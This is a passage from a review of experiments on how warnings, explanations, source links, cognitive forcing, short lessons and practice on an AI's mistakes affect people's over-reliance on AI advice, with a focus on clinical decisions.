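In the crowd task, recommendations were doubtful because the photographs were dark, blurry or otherwise flawed. Participants rejected doubtful recommendations more often than others, but still followed about 72% of them in the animal task and 59% in the crowd task. When shown no recommendation, participants correctly answered 58% of the animal questions and 71% of the crowd questions for which the recommendation was wrong, which means that many gave up an answer they would have got right.

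The videos do not seem to explain why people rejected doubtful recommendations more often. The percentages include participants who saw no video, and those who watched the one about probabilities tended to agree with doubtful recommendations slightly more, though not significantly so. Mathematical knowledge may matter, because in the animal task, people who had done well on a test of maths and logic rejected more doubtful recommendations after watching that video, while the others rejected fewer. Only one of these differences was significant. Still, someone who sees two tiny probabilities might conclude that the larger one indicates the right answer, while a red light needs less interpretation.

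In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a healthier replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Whenever the AI was uncertain, one group also read a plainly worded statement of its confidence as a percentage. Their decisions were not significantly better than those of people who saw the explanation alone, but the researchers spread 199 participants over many designs and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Bo and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the appropriate reliance ratio when they highlighted doubtful words.

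Physicians may have benefited from the traffic light because they could work through the diagnosis themselves when it turned red. Someone who can barely tell a leopard from a jaguar has little knowledge of their own to rely on.

### Describing where the system tends to fail

Designers without a reliable rating for each output may still know which kinds of cases the system gets wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested warnings about such cases on 225 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person labelled 30 items either alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and descriptions of its weak points. The AI did not explain its answers.

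Participants who had the AI's help were told at the start that it was 90% accurate. In fact, it was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% and 20% of the items in two difficult groups of five. One difficult group consisted of two similar woodpecker species, and another of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When an item from a difficult group appeared, people in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

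The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers, because people could tell the birds apart once they had a reason to look. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on these birds than people with no AI, while those who also read the description did about as well as people with no AI.

The descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult reviews. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, so participants could have been right on 80% of them by choosing the opposite of its answer. They evidently did not do this, and people find it hard to tell genuine reviews from fake ones unaided. The descriptions did not improve accuracy on the difficult satellite images either.

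Overall accuracy with the descriptions was significantly higher than with no AI for reviews and birds, but not significantly higher than with the AI alone in any task. Blanchard and colleagues' preference for such descriptions over general warnings is reasonable, but these results only partly support it. Participants' trust ratings did not change. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, but the times were unusable because crowd workers take so many breaks.

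To warn about particular cases, a hospital would need to know where its system is weak and have software that recognises those cases. That is easy if the system does poorly on images from a portable X-ray machine, because the image file can record which machine was used. It is much harder if the system fails on a rare disease that nobody has yet diagnosed in the patient.

### Why the cost of checking matters

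Acting on any warning takes work, and users may reasonably decide that it is not worth doing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people have little reason to check.

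Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Nobody received a warning.

In the first study, the explanation reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. Solving a large maze takes much more effort than spotting a path that crosses a wall. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. For instance, a highlighted path takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned more for answering correctly.

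This account helps explain why so many explanations fail. A heatmap on a chest X-ray shows where to look, but the doctor still has to interpret the lung, which is most of the work. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, some heatmaps highlighted bone density in a case of suspected pneumonia. That is much like a maze path that goes through a wall, but clinicians had to recognise it as a fault. The researchers in the maze study also deliberately made the explanations always expose the AI's errors, whereas a chatbot's account of a wrong diagnosis may contain no visible mistake.

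Easier checks and case-specific warnings can both reduce the time it takes to find an error. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and a doctor needs three minutes to check each answer thoroughly. Checking everything takes five hours and finds five errors, or one an hour. An explanation that cuts each check to 30 seconds reduces this to ten minutes per error. The red light described earlier also reduces it to about ten minutes, because it marks four of the five errors along with nine or ten right answers, leaving the doctor only 13 or 14 cases to check. The false alarms take time but don't reduce accuracy, as long as the doctor checks the flagged answers instead of simply rejecting them.

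### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A link to a source can also make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with a fictional chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with links to three real sources, and some with both or neither. Participants received no warning.

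| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average minutes (right answer / wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

People often agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, though people spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

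The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. When half of its answers were wrong, people who saw only sources were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who also saw explanations. If the rates in the table stayed the same, adding the explanation would be better once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. Most systems that a hospital would consider buying should be more accurate than that, but showing only sources would still protect people better against wrong answers.

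Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, but those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Clicking also roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. The links in this study were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike the false citations that chatbots have given many lawyers.

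Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the difference may be partly due to the three questions involved. Even so, people usually agreed with answers that the accompanying explanations refuted, which shows how little checking some of them do.

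Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them. Case-specific warnings about the explanation itself are rare in this field. However, the software would catch only explanations that contradict themselves, so it would miss a coherent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

Links and highlighted contradictions don't show how the model reached its answer. In a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues found that many participants took its explanations as a fairly accurate account of its reasoning.

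### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think even if a warning doesn't persuade them to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the practice to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions in their meal experiment. Some participants chose ingredients alone before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. Once the suggestion appeared, all of them saw the same explanation as the comparison group.

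When the AI named the wrong source of carbohydrate, people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

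Overall accuracy barely changed. People identified the carbohydrate source 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, which would explain why the gains on wrong ones barely raised overall accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

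The benefits were also uneven. Among people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy demanding mental work, over-reliance on the carbohydrate question fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The two falls are similar enough that the groups may not differ, but later work also suggests a difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing may even have made automation bias worse.

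Requiring doctors to decide before they see an AI's advice may stop them from copying its mistakes, but it may also keep them from accepting correct advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly found that people who answered first made less accurate final decisions.

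A 30-second delay on each of 100 scans adds 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, or a third more time if each scan normally takes 90 seconds. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion adds no fixed delay, but it rules out any time saved by letting the AI read first. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex. They did best on wrong suggestions when using the designs they liked and trusted least, and staff who dislike a safeguard are likely to look for a way round it.

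Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. With the red light from the earlier example, a radiologist would face the 30-second delay on 13 or 14 of every 100 scans, adding about seven minutes instead of 50. The delay would give the radiologist time to respond to the light, but it would not help catch the one error in five that the light misses.

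## Short instruction before first use: videos and tutorials

A hospital that buys an AI system may be unable to add a warning light or a delay, but it can teach staff about the system before they use it. The quickest way is a video, text or tutorial that takes a few minutes. These short lessons often leave people knowing more about AI, or at least feeling that they do. Few experiments have shown that the lessons also improve people's decisions, and several experiments were too small to detect a moderate improvement.

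### What the lessons contain

Most lessons cover how an AI system produces its output, what it does well and where it fails, and some add advice on using it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the usual rationale: people who understand how a system works and what its limits are can make better-informed decisions about when to rely on it. The aim, as with disclaimers, is appropriate reliance.

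The same paper suggests content that the lessons tested so far have mostly lacked. A lesson could teach users that a language model's explanations can be inconsistent or can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, which many users do not realise. It could also replace benchmark scores, which mean little to most people, with a plain summary of how the system is likely to perform.

A lesson has more room for reasons and examples than a notice on a screen, but users have to remember it. In most experiments, participants start the test within minutes, before they can forget much. A nurse who watched a video in March may not see a doubtful output until June, so the experiments probably show short lessons working better than they would in practice.

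Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The participants were Australian adults without a university education. Both lessons lowered people's stated intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk problems but not lower-risk ones, which is the selective caution a lesson should produce. However, the main outcome was a rating of intention, and the trial did not test whether people followed wrong answers less often.

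### Videos for radiologists

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) studied the professionals a hospital would want to train. They asked 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, to read 15 mammograms online and choose a BI-RADS category for each breast, which produced 2,760 decisions. The radiologists could click a button to see suggestions from what they believed was a real AI. In fact, the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong by one or two categories.

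The test of videos compared four groups. All could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a lump, with bars showing how much each attribute had supposedly influenced the AI's suggestion. One group watched no video. The others watched experts in medical AI present the technology's strengths, its pitfalls or both. The study used three further groups, who saw no video, to compare different amounts of explanation.

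Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the four video groups, or between the groups with more and less explanation. Overall, radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was incorrect. Some of that gap may exist because the AI was wrong on harder images, which the study can't rule out because no group worked without suggestions. But the radiologists' average errors mostly matched the AI's in size and direction, so the suggestions clearly influenced them.

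The 78% and 28% combine all seven groups, so they cannot show whether the video on pitfalls helped with the wrong suggestions. Comparing total errors could also miss such a benefit. If a video raised accuracy by 11 points on the 8 wrong suggestions and lowered it by 4 points on the 22 right ones, the total would not change.

The measure of error may also have hidden an effect of the videos. When Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories. Since 36% of all readings were wrong by at least one category, averages that small are possible only if readings that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. If the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, a video could have prevented errors in both directions without changing the average.

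These radiologists may also not have needed a warning about pitfalls. They were right 64% of the time and the AI 73%, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. General scepticism could easily have made them less accurate, and they could not have learned from a video about AI in medicine which suggestions to reject.

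The videos also did not prepare the radiologists to use the explanations. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the case attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. A lesson on reading the chart might have changed that, though it is unclear whether it would have improved their diagnoses.

### Two tutorials on the same program

A tutorial can cover the specific system people are about to use. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) taught 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals about a program that looks for nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on lung CT scans.

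Half the participants received an informative tutorial, which used three example scans to show obvious cancers, spots that the program had wrongly marked and nodules that it had missed. The others received a reflective tutorial, which added four questions and gave feedback on the answers. The average score on a test of what the program could and could not do rose from 5.7 out of 11 before the tutorials to 8.6 afterwards. Adding the questions and feedback made no statistically significant difference.

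Participants then assessed seven scans. They first recorded their own findings, then saw the program's findings and its confidence in them, and could revise their answers. Half also saw an explanation that listed each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. After seeing the program's output, participants changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of the cancer risk in 32 and their advice on follow-up in 12. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanation significantly affected these changes.

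Everyone in the experiment received a tutorial, so it cannot show how tutorials affect decisions. It shows only that two versions, which taught people about the same amount, led to similar use of the program. Both versions may have improved decisions, or neither may have. A third group with no tutorial would have helped to settle this.

These participants also showed little over-reliance for a tutorial to correct. Of their 12 changes to follow-up advice, seven replaced a wrong recommendation with a right one and only one did the reverse. Every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a tutorial would stop radiologists from ordering unnecessary scans for patients with harmless nodules, a common way for a cautious program to do harm.

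Participants who saw the explanations trusted the program less by the end (p = 0.02), which Ewals and colleagues did not expect. The others' trust did not change significantly. Some of those shown explanations had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions received different cancer probabilities. They were right to be suspicious, because two expert radiologists had written the descriptions, which did not show how the model had reached its estimates. Noticing the inconsistency lowered trust but did not detectably change how participants used the program's advice.

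### A lesson and an explanation in one experiment

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) included the comparison that the Dutch experiment lacked. In a virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, using an app that identified each mushroom from its picture. Some participants received a lesson on how the AI worked, some saw explanations of its answers, some received both, and some received neither. The explanations showed what in the picture had influenced the app's answer and gave examples for comparison.

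People who were given explanations made better decisions and had more appropriate trust in the AI. The lesson had no detectable effect on performance, and neither did participants' existing knowledge of mushrooms or AI.

This is the most informative result on short lessons because explanations improved decisions in the same task, so the experiment could have detected a benefit of that size from the lesson, but it found none. The explanations probably helped more because they concerned the mushroom on the screen. People could compare it with the examples and notice a mismatch, whereas the lesson on image recognition applied equally to every mushroom. However, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, so this result does not show that explanations generally work better than training.

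### Lessons for students and the public

Short lessons can also make people reject good advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's response. Four responses were wrong. They looked trustworthy at first, but a careful reader could find the errors, so the students apparently saw some working as well as an answer.

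About half the students first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The control group read only a brief general introduction to ChatGPT.

| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right share ÷ wrong share | 1.45 | 1.30 |

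The students did not answer before seeing the advice, so the shares cover all puzzles, not only those where a student would have disagreed with ChatGPT. The drop in how often students followed right advice was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the drop for wrong advice was not. If both drops are real, the lesson made students more cautious without helping them tell good advice from bad. It would then raise accuracy only if ChatGPT were right on fewer than about 29% of the puzzles. This also assumes that students who reject a wrong answer then find the right one, which they did in only 22 of 69 cases.

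But the study's title is stronger than its evidence supports. With so few students, the data are compatible with the lesson cutting over-reliance by about 27 percentage points or raising it by about 13. The researchers also excluded five students who had skimmed the full lesson in under 30 seconds, which may have left the lesson group with more diligent students, who might have preferred to solve the puzzles themselves even without the lesson.

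Other experiments have had better results. Puppart and Aru describe one by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text warned people that an AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. People who read the warning followed wrong advice significantly less often.

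Chiang and Yin went on to study machine learning lessons for the general public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, notes that AI literacy lessons have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. If a lesson helps the more able half of a group and does nothing for the rest, the average improvement will be half what it is among those helped, and harder to detect. A hospital also can't assume that a lesson that helped some members of the public will help its staff.

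### Understanding a system and using it well

A short lesson mainly affects understanding, which is one of the steps between a warning and a changed decision. The Dutch radiologists' test scores show that a tutorial can teach well, but they still had to apply what they had learned to each scan. Someone who knows that the program sometimes marks harmless tissue must still decide whether the spot on this scan is harmless, which takes the same scan-reading skill as before. Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that general knowledge about AI bears even less directly on the decision.

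People's own sense of what they have learned is also a poor guide. The Estonian students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limitations and risks, the part of the lesson most relevant to catching its mistakes. A hospital that asked staff only whether the training was useful would have received positive answers.

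Some evidence links knowledge of AI with better reliance. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. Knowledge may protect clinicians from overreliance, but those who know a lot about machine learning have usually chosen to learn about it and may also differ from their colleagues in confidence, seniority or specialty. The comparison also counts all agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

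### Too few people, the wrong content or too little time

Small samples could explain why the radiologist studies found no effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had an average of 13 people in each of their seven groups. Ewals and colleagues had ten for each tutorial. They planned their sample to detect differences in use as large as 30% versus 10%, and say that finding smaller effects would take a larger study. Neither experiment could rule out a benefit that a hospital would value.

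But sample size cannot explain all the results. Leichtmann and colleagues had 410 participants and found a benefit from explanations but none from the lesson. Zhou and colleagues, with 500, found that cards on how language models work did not significantly change trust or confidence. A brief account of how AI works therefore probably does little for the public. These studies are much weaker evidence about doctors, because both recruited people who were not using AI in their own profession.

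The content of the lessons seems to matter more. The mushroom experiment taught people how the AI worked, and the radiologists' videos covered medical AI in general, but Chiang and Yin's successful text described a kind of case in which the AI was less reliable. That gives people a reason to follow the advice in some cases and not in others, as did the descriptions of the AI's weak points that helped people identify woodpeckers.

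Short instruction probably shouldn't urge people to be sceptical. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI whose quality fell during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by their research centre, TRR 318. Similarly, the Estonian students became more likely to reject ChatGPT's correct answers.

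Lessons can fail in the opposite way, by teaching people what a model has learned but not when to trust it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that taught people a model's learned patterns so they could use them themselves. The tutorials helped only to a limited extent. The researchers thought this was partly because the tutorials had not established proper trust in the model's predictions, and they recommended covering both strengths and weaknesses.

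Covering both AI's strengths and its pitfalls is not enough by itself, since radiologists who watched a video on them did not make significantly fewer errors than the others. A more promising lesson would show where this particular system fails, how to recognise those failures and what to check. For a system with heatmaps, it could include a correct output with a misleading heatmap and a wrong output with a plausible one. None of these experiments tested such a lesson, so its advantage over a general video is a reasonable guess.

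Longer instruction might also help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, most of them aged 13 to 15, who used a chatbot to solve science problems. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They had also practised judging prompts and answers on other subjects.

For each problem, the researchers suggested a prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the control group (74.4% compared with 79.2%). When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were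 correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

These changes in behaviour lasted at least two days, but most of them concern how pupils questioned a chatbot, not whether they followed wrong advice that came with a convincing explanation. The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop was also longer than a short lesson, and pupils practised checking a chatbot's answers as well as hearing about its faults, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time or the practice made the difference.

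## Longer courses and practice on the system's mistakes

Trials with doctors have used much longer courses than the French pupils' two-hour workshop, but they provide little evidence of what those courses achieved. The evidence for practising on a system's mistakes is better. In several experiments, people who had seen a system fail went on to make fewer mistakes with it than people who had only received information or a warning. But practice has not always helped, and it may protect people only against the kind of mistake they have practised on.

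### Doctors after a 20-hour course

Doctors can complete a long course on AI and still do worse when its advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, recruited in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and in none for the other 22. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

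Physicians given advice that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their first-choice diagnoses scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5%. These scores are averages over all six cases, only three of which had faulty advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about twice as large.

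The trial randomised the errors, but its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), required every doctor to complete the training before taking part. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not how much the training helped them. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, which would mean the course halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it had no effect.

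The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias. As in the mammography experiment, however, no group worked without the AI, so over-reliance may account for only part of the gap. Suppose doctors score 70% on a hard case by themselves and 90% with good advice. A doctor who recognises and ignores bad advice will still score 20 points lower than a colleague who gets good advice.

Two other trials also leave open whether training helps, because all their participants had been trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* studied 60 physicians, and the traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, studied 72. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then give both halves a mix of correct and incorrect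 advice.

### A lecture and a case for medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who did badly before consulting the chatbot gained the most.

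The students gave both rankings after the lecture, so these figures show the effect of the chatbot, not of the lecture. No comparison group skipped the lecture, so the figures can't show whether it kept more students from getting worse. The 94 students whose accuracy did not change may also include some who rejected good advice.

Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the others did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. That goes a little too far, because the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, and someone who suspected that the chatbot had misled them could still call it influential. The researchers sensibly recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards, since the 26 who got worse could then find out what had gone wrong.

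### Learning which cases the AI gets wrong

Practice with feedback builds that discovery into the training. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a procedure that takes the user through four steps for each practice question:

1. The user answers the question or leaves it to the AI.
2. The user learns the right answer, what the AI answered and whether leaving the question to the AI was the better choice.
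3. The user sees two related questions, one for which the same choice is best and one for which it is not, along with words typical of the group.
4. The user writes a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about politics", which stays available during the test.

A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty crowd workers practised on nine questions about Wikipedia passages, then answered 15 test questions without feedback. They had to decide whether to use the AI's answer to each test question without seeing it. Another 50 workers had no practice but could see the answer before deciding. Neither group saw an explanation during the test.

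Both groups did about equally well, averaging 58.2 with practice and 57.6 without on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. People who had practised did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6), but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8), because they more often left it questions that it got wrong. The comparison was unfair to them, however, because they could not see the AI's answers before deciding, and anyone who can see an answer can reject an obviously bad one. The result does not show whether practice would help a doctor who sees the AI's advice.

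Only half of the people who practised wrote down the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, for instance that the AI was good at questions about people when it was only good at questions about musicians. People who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may simply have been more careful. On two topics the practice had not covered, trained and untrained workers again scored similarly (70.9 and 72.9), so there was no sign that practice helped there either.

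### Giving people the rules

Because so many people drew the wrong lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote the rules for them. They first recorded how well people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing that choice:

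**gain from a rule = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make if they followed the rule**

Suppose people with an AI's help make 30 mistakes on 100 photographs of motorways at night, and the AI alone makes 15. Following the rule "use the AI for motorways at night" would then give 15 more right answers. The algorithm avoids very small or very broad groups and looks for groups in which the same choice is best for most cases. A language model describes each group in words, then revises the description after seeing cases it wrongly includes or leaves out.

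The training resembles the earlier procedure, but after each practice case the user reads the rule instead of writing one. The user also sees how accurate people and the AI are on that group of cases, and can browse more examples. At the end, the user repeats any lesson they got wrong.

The researchers tested this on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. A real AI gave its answer with a confidence score and, as an explanation, drew a box around the light it had detected. Each group had 50 participants, and each participant judged 20 images in every condition they were tested in. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time.

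| What participants received | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI answer" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | – |
| AI, with written information about it | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| The same, plus practice and feedback without rules | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| The same, plus practice, feedback and rules | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Practice, feedback and rules, plus reminders of the rules during the test | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Written information and reminders, without practice | 81.4% | 21.4% |

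Practice with rules improved accuracy by 5.4 points over written information alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The written information was more informative than most disclaimers because it gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 62% for those with one to four traffic lights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practising on a system's strengths and weaknesses can help more than reading about them.

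It is less clear that the rules mattered. Practice without them did not significantly improve accuracy over written information, but accuracy was only 2.2 points lower than with the rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without rules also practised on cases chosen by a different algorithm.

People used the AI's answer more often after practice, so the training did not discourage them from using it. However, Mozannar and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, and someone could agree with the AI without pressing the button. When reminders followed the practice, people pressed the button for two-thirds of the images and did about as well as the AI alone. They may have been following the reminders instead of looking at the photographs.

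The same training did not help people answer exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence rationale for each answer. Accuracy was 74.4% with practice and 75.0% without, although a benefit of up to about 4 percentage points remains possible. The researchers suggest that practice added little because the AI was far more accurate than people working alone, and because its rationales sometimes expressed uncertainty. This result matters for hospitals that use chatbots, since their doctors also receive written reasons.

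The method also works only if the AI's mistakes fall into groups people can recognise. Before their 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues analysed one of the best real models for their task and found only a few small groups of errors, which was one reason they simulated an AI instead. A good medical system may make rare, scattered mistakes that no simple rule covers. Mozannar and colleagues also warn that someone could fabricate the AI's answers during practice to make workers rely on it too much. A hospital would do better to choose practice cases from its own records than to accept the supplier's selection.

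### Correcting the AI's explanations

Few courses teach people to doubt an AI's explanations as well as its answers. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried to teach this with a debugging exercise, in which people look for faults in the AI's output and correct them. The study's 234 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI highlighted the ten words that had supposedly influenced its answer most, coloured by whether each suggested a genuine or a fake review.

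All participants judged ten reviews, worked on eight more, then judged another ten. For about three-quarters of them, the middle eight were the debugging exercise. They changed the colour of any word they thought the AI had marked wrongly and said whether the AI's answer was right. They then learned whether it was right and which wrongly marked words they had missed. For example, the AI had marked "hotel" as a sign of a fake review when it should have been neutral. The comparison group judged the same eight reviews with the AI's advice and explanations, but without the exercise or feedback.

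In disputed cases, the people who did the exercise changed as follows:

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong advice followed | 36% | 39% |
| Accuracy of final answers, all cases | 67% | 63% |

Under-reliance rose from 62% to 70%, and over-reliance did not fall. But the exercise may not have caused this, because the changes did not differ significantly between people who did it and those who did not. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, and some may have become tired. The figures for wrong advice are also unreliable, because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews in each set.

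The choice of practice cases may have made the exercise less effective by reinforcing participants' low opinion of the AI. They already thought it was right about six times in ten, when it was right eight times in ten, and in the exercise it was wrong on half the reviews. People need to see plenty of mistakes to learn from them, but may then assume that the AI makes mistakes that often. Trainers should at least tell them how common mistakes are in normal use.

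The exercise also covered only one of the two ways an explanation can be faulty. The researchers used guidelines on spotting fake reviews, not evidence of what had influenced the model, to decide how each word should be coloured. Participants could therefore learn whether a highlighted word was a good reason for the answer, but not whether the model had used it.

### Operators who have seen the system fail

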